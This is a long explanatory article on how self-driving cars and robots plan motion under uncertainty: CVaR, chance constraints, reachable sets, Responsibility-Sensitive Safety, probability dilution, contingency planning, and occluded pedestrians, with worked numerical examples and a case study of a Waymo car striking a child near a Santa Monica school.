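The value at risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded with probability *α*, and a chance constraint limits only the VaR. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst *α* fraction of outcomes. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes CVaR as a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. If the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is within the safe limit, the smallest loss among them must be too, so at most 5% of all outcomes can be unsafe.

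For the pedestrian, we use the impact speed as the loss and count it as zero when the car doesn't hit her. Up to 12 m/s, all the collisions fit within the worst 5% of outcomes, so their average is:

CVaR = (*v*/240 × 2*v*/3) / 0.05 = *v*²/18

The CVaR is 8 m/s when the car drives at 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s when it drives at 8 m/s. Limiting the CVaR to 2 m/s allows the car to drive at 6 m/s, where the collision probability is 2.5%. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) warns that a CVaR level of 5% does not mean that the system runs a 5% risk.

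Planners usually estimate CVaR from sampled futures, few of which fall in the tail. With 128 samples, the worst 5% is about six futures and the worst 1% is one or two, so the estimate can jump from one planning cycle to the next.

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, compared the tail with the average. In their simulation, a robot drove through bottlenecks that moving obstacles could close. It scored each possible command by:

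score = average progress − *λ* × CVaR of the risk

All the versions below except the last also had a simple filter that checked each command for immediate danger.

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail risk, forecasts updated from recent motion | 60 of 60 | 0 | 536 ms |
| Tail risk, fixed forecasts | 60 of 60 | 0 | 429 ms |
| Average risk | 59 of 60 | 1 | 428 ms |
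| Tail risk without the filter | 11 of 60 | 28 | 408 ms |

Scoring the tail instead of the average prevented one collision in 60 runs, which could be due to chance. The filter made a much larger difference. All these versions are several times too slow for a car that replans every 100 milliseconds. On a public benchmark, two established planners did better than Han and Zhu's.

### Guarantees against everything possible

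The strictest rule uses no probabilities. A reachable set contains every place that a road user could get to within a given time. For someone at position *y*₀ with initial speed *s*₀ and maximum acceleration *a*:

*R*(*t*) = all positions *y* with |*y* − *y*₀| ≤ *s*₀*t* + *at*²/2

A plan passes the check if, at every time *t* until the car has passed or stopped, the space the car occupies does not overlap *R*(*t*). Planners normally also set a maximum speed.

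If the pedestrian can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² from a standstill, she can reach the lane in half a second. The car needs that long just to react, so at any speed there is a moment when she could step out and be hit, and no speed satisfies the guarantee.

But a car 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane can move over and leave 1.5 m between its side and her feet. With a top speed of 3 m/s, she then needs at least 0.875 seconds to get in front of it. The car can pass if 0.5 + *v*/16 is no more than 0.875, which allows speeds up to 6 m/s.

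The table shows the highest speed each rule allows, or the best speed for expected cost. The right-hand column assumes that she needs 0.875 seconds under every rule.

| Rule | Setting | 0.5 m gap | 1.5 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Impact at 10 m/s equals an hour's delay | 3.7 m/s | 6.8 m/s |
| Chance constraint | 5% | 12.0 m/s | 13 m/s (no slowing) |
| Chance constraint | 1% | 2.4 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
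| CVaR | Worst 5% average at most 2 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 10.9 m/s |
| Reachable set | Up to 4 m/s² and 3 m/s | 0 | 6.0 m/s |

A rule's setting can matter as much as the kind of rule. With the 0.5 m gap, tightening the chance constraint from 5% to 1% lowers the speed from 12 to 2.4 m/s, and the speeds for expected cost and CVaR lie between them. Moving over by a metre raises the speed under every rule.

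The guarantee depends on how accurate its model of motion is. Reachability analysis can also account for how the car itself moves, but Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that the full computation takes too long to repeat for every new scene. He instead trained neural networks on solutions computed beforehand. The networks learn only a correction that makes a directly measured distance more cautious, so even a badly trained one never marks the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, though it can still misjudge the area around the obstacle.

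### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A self-driving car could hardly drive at all if it had to allow for everything other drivers could physically do. In the middle lane of a busy highway, for instance, no action by the car can rule out a crash, because the surrounding cars could swerve into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a crash as long as others behave within reasonable limits. The model, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

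"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because showing safety by test driving would take too many miles. It estimates that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles, and argues that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing that directly would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would restart the count. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are well over 30 million but only 1/150 of 30 billion.

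The best-known part of RSS is the safe following distance:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*_f²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *v*_f is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the response time. RSS assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

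The proof compares stopping distances. It assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, so once the two cars have the same speed, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 13 m/s, *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². Then:

*d* = 6.5 + 0.25 + 24.5 − 10.6 = 20.7 m

That is a gap of 1.6 seconds. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 8.4 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would rise to 31 m.

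Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that RSS depends on these limits. A high *B* covers more of what real cars do but makes the self-driving car very defensive. If *B* is low, the proof doesn't apply whenever another car brakes harder than that. They wanted regulators to set the values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says RSS is valuable because it breaks safety down into conditions that a car can check.

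Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined whether anyone could choose good values for how hard each car might brake. Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye and paid for the research. They pointed out that new tyres can make the front car brake harder than expected, while worn brakes or ice can make the rear car brake less hard. The front car might also stop abruptly because it hits a boulder.

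For two cars travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), the calculated following distance was 40.5 m when both had good grip. It was 727 m when the rear car was on ice and the front car could brake at more than 1 g. A car that always allowed for the second case would leave too large a gap to be useful on a dry road.

The group also found collisions that the original formula misses. If the rear car can brake harder, the gap can be smallest before both cars have stopped. Suppose both cars travel at 13 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car responds after half a second, without accelerating, and brakes at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car closes the gap by half a metre while it is reacting and by another half metre before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of 1 m.

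One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as a dry, flat highway or a hill with ice, and prove safety within each using that set's limits. This makes the proof practical, but safety then depends on the probability that the car has identified the right set. The car could use prior knowledge to choose, such as a freezing forecast before a bridge, or the fact that a child may well follow a ball rolling into the street. If it wrongly classifies the road as dry, the proof for dry roads doesn't show that it is driving safely.

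### What the limit applies to

A 1% limit on collision probability means little without knowing what the 1% covers. Many planners apply it to each time step separately. An eight-second plan with a step every tenth of a second has 80 steps. If each has a 1% chance of a collision, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one collision is:

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 55%

*Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) assumes that collision risks at different time steps are independent. But for one pedestrian, consecutive steps are closely related. If she is in the lane at one moment, she is probably still there a tenth of a second later, so 80 steps with a 1% risk each may add up to a total risk only a little above 1%. If the planner has no information about how the steps are related, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 80%. To guarantee a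 total of at most 1%, the planner would have to limit each step to 0.0125%.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with a safety requirement over a window of time and uses it to derive the maximum acceptable risk at each step.

Even when a car limits the risk of each whole plan, risk adds up over a trip. If it passes 30 people on a street, each with a true 1% chance of a collision, the chance of hitting at least one is 26%. By contrast, a limit of one fatal accident per million hours, spread over 36,000 planning cycles an hour, allows a risk of about three in 100 billion per cycle.

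A car with a 1% risk limit can still be reasonably safe because it follows only the first tenth of a second of each plan before making a new one. By the time the risky part arrives, the car has usually slowed down or seen that the pedestrian is waiting. Engineers therefore tune the limit in tests, and the real accident rate also depends on how well the later plans respond.

Satellite operators face a similar difficulty. They estimate a collision probability for each close approach, and some add these up to get a long-term risk. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the total may not match how often collisions would happen.

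### Probability dilution

The rule "when unsure, slow down" works only if the calculated risk rises as the car becomes less certain, but with a chance constraint, the calculated risk can fall.

Suppose the centre line of a car's path passes 2 m to the side of a cyclist's predicted position, and the car hits the cyclist if the true position is less than 1 m from that line. A collision then happens only if the forecast is wrong by between 1 and 3 m towards the car. The table gives the probability of this for different standard deviations, and the probability of a collision if the car drives straight at the predicted position. The last column gives the distance the car must keep to avoid everything in the central 95% of the forecast, which is 1 m plus 1.96 standard deviations.

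| Standard deviation | Passing at 2 m | Driving straight at the predicted position | 95% keep-out distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2% | 95% | 2.0 m |
| 1 m | 16% | 68% | 3.0 m |
| 2 m | 24% | 38% | 4.9 m |
| 5 m | 15% | 16% | 10.8 m |
| 20 m | 4% | 4% | 40.2 m |

When the car passes at 2 m, a 5% limit accepts the first and last forecasts and rejects the three in the middle. The first is precise enough to justify passing. The last is so uncertain that little of its probability falls in any 2 m strip, and the car could even aim straight at the cyclist's predicted position without exceeding the limit. This effect is called probability dilution.

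A spread of 20 m is plausible, because an error of 2.5 m/s in the car's estimate of a road user's speed becomes a 20 m position error over an eight-second forecast. Dilution also affects small robots. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* calculates a collision probability of only 14.8% for a robot and an obstacle that are touching according to their estimated positions.

Satellite operators identified the problem about two decades ago. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) traces it to treating ignorance as randomness. If the cyclist were going to end up at a random place along a 40 m stretch, a low collision probability would be right. But if the cyclist is already on a collision course and the car's sensors can't detect it, worse data lowers the calculated probability without making anyone safer.

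Their theorem is that this can't be avoided with ordinary probability distributions. The distribution gives little probability to a small enough area around the true position, wherever that is, so it gives nearly all its probability to the false statement that the true position lies elsewhere. This matters when the small area is one that people care about, as it is for collisions, which require two objects to be in nearly the same place.

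Good calibration doesn't fully answer the objection. A 4% collision probability may be right on average over many vague forecasts, but a car with a 5% limit would not respond in any of those cases, including the 4% that were heading for a collision.

Dilution also delays the response. As two satellites approach each other, the calculated probability of collision usually starts low because the data are poor, rises as the data improve, and then drops sharply if the satellites are going to miss (Hejduk and Snow, 2024, *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*). Similarly, a car approaching the cyclist under a 5% limit would keep its speed while the calculated probability was 4% and brake only when better data raised it to 15%, when it had less road left to stop in.

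### The experiment with miscalibrated robots

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports both dilution and its opposite in simulation. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 m/s drove 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide, among people who walked past it or across its path. Twenty times a second, it sampled 400 possible command sequences for the next two seconds, penalized them for predicted collision risk, and rejected any whose risk exceeded 5% at any of 40 time steps.

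The planner combined two sources of uncertainty: where the people would go and where the robot itself was. The researchers made each either overconfident, with stated errors that were too small, or underconfident, with stated errors that were too large. They ran each combination at least 100 times. These are the results for the most crowded of three scenes:

| Forecasts of people | Robot's own position | Reached the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk | Time in contact |
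|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

With overconfident forecasts, the robot predicted a risk below 0.1% but was touching someone about 5% of the time. With underconfident forecasts and an overconfident position estimate, the robot predicted more risk, slowed down and reached the goal most often. It also took longer, which Serfling and colleagues compare to a robot that freezes. When both the forecasts and the position estimate were underconfident, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, its predicted risk halved, and its success rate fell from 95.41% to 67.33%. With about 100 runs for each combination, that drop of 28 percentage points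 is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the drop to dilution, and the fall in predicted risk fits that explanation. But they varied the confidence in the robot's position by changing the noise settings of the filter that estimates it, which may also have made the estimate worse, and the corridor had no landmarks to correct it. The success rate also fell from 88% to 47% when the forecasts were overconfident, in a case where the predicted risk was already close to zero. A test that kept the position estimates the same and changed only their stated error would separate the two explanations.

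The underconfident forecasts were also extreme, since their variance grew by a factor of 1.2 at every step, which multiplies the standard deviation by 38 over 40 steps. In the least crowded scene, the robot reached the goal at least 98% of the time with all four combinations.

In all four rows, the predicted risk was lower than the actual rate of contact, even where the inputs overstated the uncertainty.

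### Remedies and what they cost

Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. For the cyclist, a 1% limit rules out the precise forecast, which gives a 2% risk, but still allows any forecast with a standard deviation above about 80 m. Balch and colleagues calculated the effect for a 0.044% probability threshold used at NASA. When the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites was ten times their combined radius, the threshold flagged 91% of head-on collisions. It flagged 65% when the uncertainty was 20 times the combined radius, and none when it was above about 34 times.

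They propose acting whenever the two objects' uncertainty regions overlap. For the car, this means using the keep-out distance in the last column of the dilution table, which grows with the uncertainty. This rule rejects every forecast in the table except the most precise one. The drawback is that a standard deviation of 20 m closes 40 m of road on either side of the cyclist, which leaves the car nowhere to go in traffic.

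Another remedy, from the satellite researcher Salvatore Alfano, is to replace a diluted probability with the highest value that any smaller uncertainty would give, which is 24% for the cyclist. A 5% limit would then reject any path within about 10 m of the predicted position whenever the forecast is vague. This rules out less road than the keep-out distance does at 20 m, but the excluded area stops growing if uncertainty increases further.

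CVaR helps if the planner applies it to the right quantity. If the car averages its true distance from the cyclist over the closest 5% of outcomes, it still accepts the path once the standard deviation exceeds about 32 m. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) uses a signed safety margin and assumes it follows a bell curve, so the average of the worst 5% is the expected margin minus 2.06 standard deviations. If the expected margin is 1 m, this average is −0.03 m for a standard deviation of 0.5 m and −40 m for one of 20 m. It keeps falling because the calculation also counts a cyclist far beyond the other side of the car as a collision. The method also requires a larger margin when the car is unsure how the other person tends to behave.

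*DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) allows for errors in the distribution itself. It requires the average clearance over the worst fraction *ε* of cases to be at least *r*/*ε*, where *r* sets how far the true distribution may differ from the recorded samples. With *r* at 5 cm, a tail of 5% adds 1 m of clearance and a tail of 1% adds 5 m. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction to correct the calculated clearance, but the correction can be unreliable in a new kind of scene.

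NASA's analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman doubt that such caution is worthwhile. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, they conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others, because the proposed remedies would add a lot of work. A manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's mission and can go wrong, so they want good evidence of danger before moving a satellite. Hejduk and Snow add that about 92% of the objects that could disable a satellite in low orbit are too small to track, and that operators accept this risk. They therefore see little sense in demanding large manoeuvres to avoid objects that operators can barely locate.

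NASA's objection is weaker for a car on a city street. In the first section's example, braking gently to 8 m/s for one pedestrian and speeding up again took only about 1.6 seconds longer than holding 13 m/s. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to reduce the uncertainty, which Balch and colleagues recommend doing for satellites when there is time to gather more data. On a fast road with traffic close behind, slowing down has greater drawbacks, and NASA's objection is stronger.

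## Slowing down to keep a safe stop available

A planner often brakes because it predicts a collision, as the Zoox taxi's planner did in Las Vegas when the car ahead stopped. It can also slow down when a collision is unlikely, so that the car can still stop if another road user does something unexpected. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb will probably wait, but slowing down gives the car more time to see whether she does.

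At 13 m/s the car needs 27.6 m for a firm stop. From 40 m away, it can hold that speed for just under a second and still stop short of her with firm braking. If it instead starts braking gently at once, at 2 m/s², it has just over 3.1 seconds before it must brake firmly, and by then it has slowed to 6.7 m/s. At ten sensor frames a second, that gives it 31 frames instead of 9. In the earlier tracking example, the probability that she had set off rose from 10% to 63% after only half a second of walking, so an extra 2.2 seconds of observation is very useful.

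### Contingency planning

Now suppose that the pedestrian is walking down a garden path that meets the pavement 40 m ahead of the car. She will reach the end of it in 1.5 seconds. The forecast gives an 80% chance that she turns along the pavement and a 20% chance that she walks straight on into the road. A contingency planner handles this as follows:

1. It takes the separate futures from the forecast, here "turns" and "walks on".
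2. It draws up a plan for each future.
3. It makes the plans identical until the car should be able to tell the futures apart, here for the first 1.5 seconds.
4. It rejects any shared beginning that would leave the car unable to stop for her if she walks on.
5. It picks the cheapest set of plans that remains, weighting the cost of each branch by its probability.
6. The car carries out the first tenth of a second, and the planner starts again with new data.

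In symbols, with *p*ᵢ the probability of future *i* and *C* the cost of a plan:

minimise Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*C*(planᵢ), where all the plans are the same until time *t*ₛ and each is collision-free in its own future

The third step is needed because the car can't brake for one future and hold its speed for the other at the same time. Without this step, the planner would fit each plan to its own future and have no single action to carry out now.

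The table compares this with planning only for the most likely future and with a single plan that has to be safe in both futures. Each change of plan after 1.5 seconds includes a half-second reaction time.

| Plan | First 1.5 seconds | Speed after 1.5 s | If she walks into the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest future | Holds speed | 13 m/s | Must brake at 6.0 m/s² |
| Contingency | Brakes at 1.2 m/s² | 11.2 m/s | Must brake at 3.9 m/s² |
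| Worst case | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² | 9.8 m/s | Keeps braking at 2.1 m/s² |

The car that planned for the most likely future can still stop, but a human driver following one second behind would probably hit it. The contingency car needs only firm braking to stop. If she turns along the pavement, it speeds up again at the same gentle rate and loses about 0.2 seconds. The worst-case car loses about half a second even if it abandons its stop the moment she turns, because it had been braking as though it would get no new information on the way.

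The method depends on the planner's estimate of when the situation will become clear. If the estimate is half a second but the pedestrian's intention takes 1.5 seconds to become clear, the shared beginning of the plans can be too fast. Frequent replanning corrects some of this, because each new plan must again leave room for a stop. The method also needs a branch for what actually happens, which the forecasts for the towed pickup in Phoenix probably lacked. Because forecasts can miss what happens, some planners check the stop against a reachable set, which covers everything other road users could do within assumed limits.

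### Planning around what the car will learn

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, produces the same behaviour without anyone listing the branches. It describes a decision-maker who can't see the true state of the world and instead keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each possible state. The value of a belief is:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [*R*(*b*, *a*) + Σₒ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)]

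Here *R* is the expected immediate reward for action *a*, *o* is what the car may observe next, and *b*′ is the belief after that observation. Since *V*(*b*′) is also a maximum over actions, the car can choose a different next action for each possible observation.

For the pedestrian on the garden path, suppose that holding speed has a penalty of 0 if she turns and 20 if she walks on, because the car would have to brake hard. Slowing gently has a penalty of 1 if she turns and 6 if she walks on, and stopping has a penalty of 8 either way. With a 20% chance that she walks on, the average penalties are 4 for holding speed, 2 for slowing and 8 for stopping, so the car slows. If a hedge hid the end of the path and the car expected to see nothing before it arrived, slowing gently would only delay the choice between going and stopping without giving the car more information, and a full stop would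 be the better plan.

The same formula can favour a movement made mainly to see more, such as edging forward to look round a parked van. Researchers who model human drivers call these epistemic actions. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) notes that drivers in the emergencies it simulated had little opportunity for them. Looking more carefully doesn't help much once an oncoming car is swerving.

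*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) notes that the computation needed to solve a POMDP grows very quickly when positions and speeds are continuous, as they are in real traffic. Faster solvers sample possible futures, which makes them unreliable for rare events, and they have difficulty producing smooth driving.

### People the car cannot see

The Highway Code's rule about stopping within the distance you can see to be clear is a contingency plan for something hidden. If the car can see a distance *d*, reacts in time *t* and brakes at *a*, its highest speed is:

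*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

A car with 12 m of clear view, a half-second reaction time and firm braking at 4 m/s² can travel at up to √(4 + 96) − 2 = 8 m/s (18 mph) and still stop within the distance it can see. Counting on emergency braking would allow 10.4 m/s but leave no braking force in reserve. On a single-lane road, there may be an oncoming vehicle, and both have to stop within the same 12 m. With 6 m each, the limit falls to 5.2 m/s.

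This speed protects someone standing in the road just beyond the car's view, but not someone who comes out from the side. The previous section's reachable-set rule allowed 6 m/s past a visible pedestrian standing 1.5 m from the car's side, because she had to accelerate from rest. A hidden child may already be running, and at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in half a second. That is the car's whole reaction time, so no speed guarantees that the car will miss the child.

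Software can assume that someone might be anywhere in a hidden area. That is very cautious, and the car can often rule out part of the area using earlier sensor data. If its sensors showed that the space behind a van was empty one second ago, a person who moves at up to 3 m/s can be no more than 3 m into it now. Nyberg worked on this kind of tracking before adding it to a contingency planner.

Nyberg and colleagues list three Waymo collisions in which a larger vehicle blocked the view: a car behind a city bus in San Francisco in October 2023, a cyclist behind a delivery truck in San Francisco in February 2024, and a left-turning vehicle behind an SUV in Phoenix, reported in April 2024. The injuries were minor. Nyberg and colleagues also cite Apple's 2023 report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which described 11 occasions when a safety driver had to take over because something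 blocked the sensors' view.

### Slowing before the crest of a hill

The group's planner chooses the car's speed along a fixed lane. Every 0.2 seconds it builds a tree of possible speed profiles covering the next five seconds, in five stages. At each stage it samples 128 continuations of every profile it has kept, sorts the results into 32 speed bins and keeps the best-scoring profile in each. Profiles score worse the more jerk they have and the further they are from the target speed.

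A profile must pass two tests to stay in the tree. It must avoid every visible road user, assuming they move as predicted and nobody new appears. The car must also be able to brake to a halt from the end of each stage without hitting anyone, visible or hidden, wherever they could be by then. If no profile passes, the car carries out the emergency stop it checked in the previous cycle. A safe stop is therefore always available, provided the car had one at the start and the reachable sets cover what others can do.

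Nyberg and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target of 15 m/s. The distance it could see shrank from 50 m to 15 m. In one run the road beyond was empty, and in the other a stationary vehicle stood out of sight. They compared three versions:

- A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time when the stationary vehicle came into view.
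- The same planner with a separate safety check drove normally for about two seconds and then braked as hard as it could, whether or not anything was there. With a vehicle ahead, it stopped just in time. On the empty road, it accelerated rapidly afterwards until the check stepped in again.
- The new planner slowed early, never needed the check, and stopped in time for the stationary vehicle.

The stopping formula explains the abrupt braking. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and the simulated car's maximum braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. If it can see only 15 m ahead, it can go no faster than 11.3 m/s to be able to stop in that distance. A safety check accepts any plan from which a maximum-braking stop is still possible, so the planner can use up the entire margin before the check rejects a plan. Hard braking is then the only option left. Slowing evenly from 14 to 11.3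 m/s over the 35 m before the view reaches its minimum takes only about 1 m/s², but the planner has to know about the restriction early enough to start.

The demonstration used one hill, so it produced speed curves but no collision rate. The simulated car also perceived everything in its line of sight perfectly, which a real car does not. The researchers suggest treating the edges of the visible area as hidden too.

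### Learning how much caution each driver needs

Assuming worst-case limits on other drivers' acceleration makes a car slow down for everybody. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead adjust the limits for each visible driver. Their software starts by assuming that a driver will accelerate by at most 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it. Whenever it observes acceleration outside that range, it enlarges the range and the driver's reachable set, so the set stays small for a steady driver.

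The planner computes two trajectories for the next four seconds. The nominal trajectory is based on the assumption that other vehicles keep their current velocity, while the contingency trajectory stays out of their reachable sets. The two are identical for the first five steps, or 0.4 seconds, and the planner minimises a weighted sum of their costs.

The main test used recorded highway traffic in which a vehicle changed lanes, paused, and then abruptly cut across again as the self-driving car approached at 20 m/s. The group ran it three times at each of 11 starting gaps, from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds.

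| Planner | Collisions | Closest approach | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecasts only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| ST-RHC, an earlier planner with constant-velocity forecasts | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s |
| Two trajectories, worst-case limits | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| An earlier planner with learned limits but one trajectory | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Two trajectories, learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

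The full design, which combined two trajectories with learned limits, was 3% slower than the version that trusted its forecasts, while worst-case limits made it 21% slower. Two trajectories with worst-case limits were slow, and so was a single trajectory with learned limits, although the single-trajectory planner also used a different solver. Its peak sideways jerk was more than three times as high, because its whole path had to change each time a reachable set grew.

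The zero collision rates are weak evidence of safety because all 33 runs of each planner replayed the same cut-in, with three repeats at each of 11 gaps. The two forecast-based planners' collision rates equal exactly 3 and 2 of the 11 gaps, so the three repeats at each gap probably had the same outcome. The comparison is then closer to 0 in 11 against 2 or 3 in 11. In a second simulated scene, an oncoming vehicle suddenly turned across the car's path at a junction. The same two forecast-based planners crashed, and the full design got through with 0.55 m to spare.

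The planner also slowed down when the researchers multiplied the variance of the sensor noise by ten. Its average speed fell to 15.9 m/s, and its closest approach grew to 3.84 m. A reachable set can only grow with uncertainty, so this design avoids the probability dilution that made Serfling and colleagues' robot speed up.

The car drove more cautiously when the shared beginning was longer. With up to 10 shared steps (0.8 seconds), it drove more boldly. With 20 or more (at least 1.6 seconds), it slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear, because its actions had to suit both possibilities for longer.

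Yang and colleagues prove that the car stays safe as long as other drivers stay within the learned limits. For normal driving, the proof also requires the limits to stay unchanged for longer than the four-second planning horizon. A driver who swerves after a minute of steady driving breaks both conditions just when the guarantee is needed. The car adapted quickly enough in the tests, but the proof does not guarantee that it always will.

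### The school drop-off in Santa Monica

The child hit outside the Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026 had been hidden from the car. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when the nine-year-old ran out, and it hit her at under 6 mph. Waymo said the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV.

According to the NTSB, the girl got out of the right rear door of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane, on the side away from the Waymo. The SUV ahead of hers, a Chevrolet Suburban, stood between her and the approaching car. She came from the Waymo's left, and it hit her near its front right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path.

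Waymo's speeds allow a rough reconstruction of the collision. If the car reacted in half a second, braked at 8 m/s² and hit her at 6 mph, it travelled about 7 m in the 1.1 seconds or so between detecting her and hitting her. Waymo's modelled human driver, who hits her at 14 mph, would have started braking about a quarter of a second later. The table applies both reaction times to other approach speeds, with the same 7 m of warning.

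| Approach speed | Impact speed, Waymo's reaction | Impact speed, modelled human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 23 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The estimate treats the girl as standing in the car's path. But she was nearly across, and a slower car would also have arrived later, so it might have missed her.

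The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, and at the limit even its fast reaction would have made almost no difference. A human driver at the same 17 mph would probably have hit her much harder, as Waymo argues. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made the same point at a Senate hearing in February, saying that the system "would have reacted faster" than an attentive human, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. But a human with the slower reaction would have avoided the collision by approaching at 13 mph, so the earlier adjustment that Philip Koopman expected of a careful driver need only have been 4 mph.

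Waymo's comparison can't settle this, because it puts the human driver in "this same situation", which includes the approach speed. Its description fits the NIEON model, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) test the software in situations where another road user does something surprising and the car has to take urgent evasive action. They require it to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios. The model is a demanding standard for reactions, because no real driver is always attentive and because the researchers take the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right in each scenario, while a human would have to choose one in advance. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk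 for the responding driver.

However, the model responds only once another road user does something the driver did not expect. The test measures how well a driver copes with a child running out, but not whether the driver should have expected one. Kusano and colleagues describe it as one of many tests that Waymo uses, so the company may assess approach speeds elsewhere.

The lane ahead was probably clear for more than the 11 m that a firm stop from 17 mph takes, so the rule about stopping within the visible distance would have allowed that speed. The car could not have moved at all if it had to guarantee that it would never hit a child running out between two stopped cars. The case for 13 mph therefore has to rest on probability, and the surroundings made a hidden child much more likely than on an ordinary street. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, lists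 other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, during normal drop-off hours. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. A planner could use this information by assigning a higher probability to a child in each hidden gap.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 28 January, five days after the crash. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles running Waymo's fifth-generation software. The regulator said it would examine how cautiously the car drove that day and how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that federal records showed one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child.

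The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March and had still not determined a probable cause in September. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

NHTSA has asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and what paths the software had planned and predicted in the 30 seconds before contact. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces these questions but leaves the answers blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software had raised its estimate of the chance that a child was hidden before she appeared.

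## When caution stops the car from moving

A car that allows for a hidden child in every gap and every pedestrian who might step out can fail to move at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. They were studying robots in crowds, but a car can freeze in the same way at a busy crossing or at the end of a slip road. Shen and colleagues still list the problem among the challenges of planning around moving people and vehicles.

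### How every path becomes too risky

Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose two pedestrians are walking side by side towards the car, 5 m apart, and the software estimates each one's sideways speed with a typical error of 0.5 m/s. The typical error in each predicted position grows by half a metre every second. If the planner avoids the central 95% of each forecast, the gap between the two regions becomes narrower than a 2 m car about 1.5 seconds into the forecast and disappears after about 2.6 seconds.

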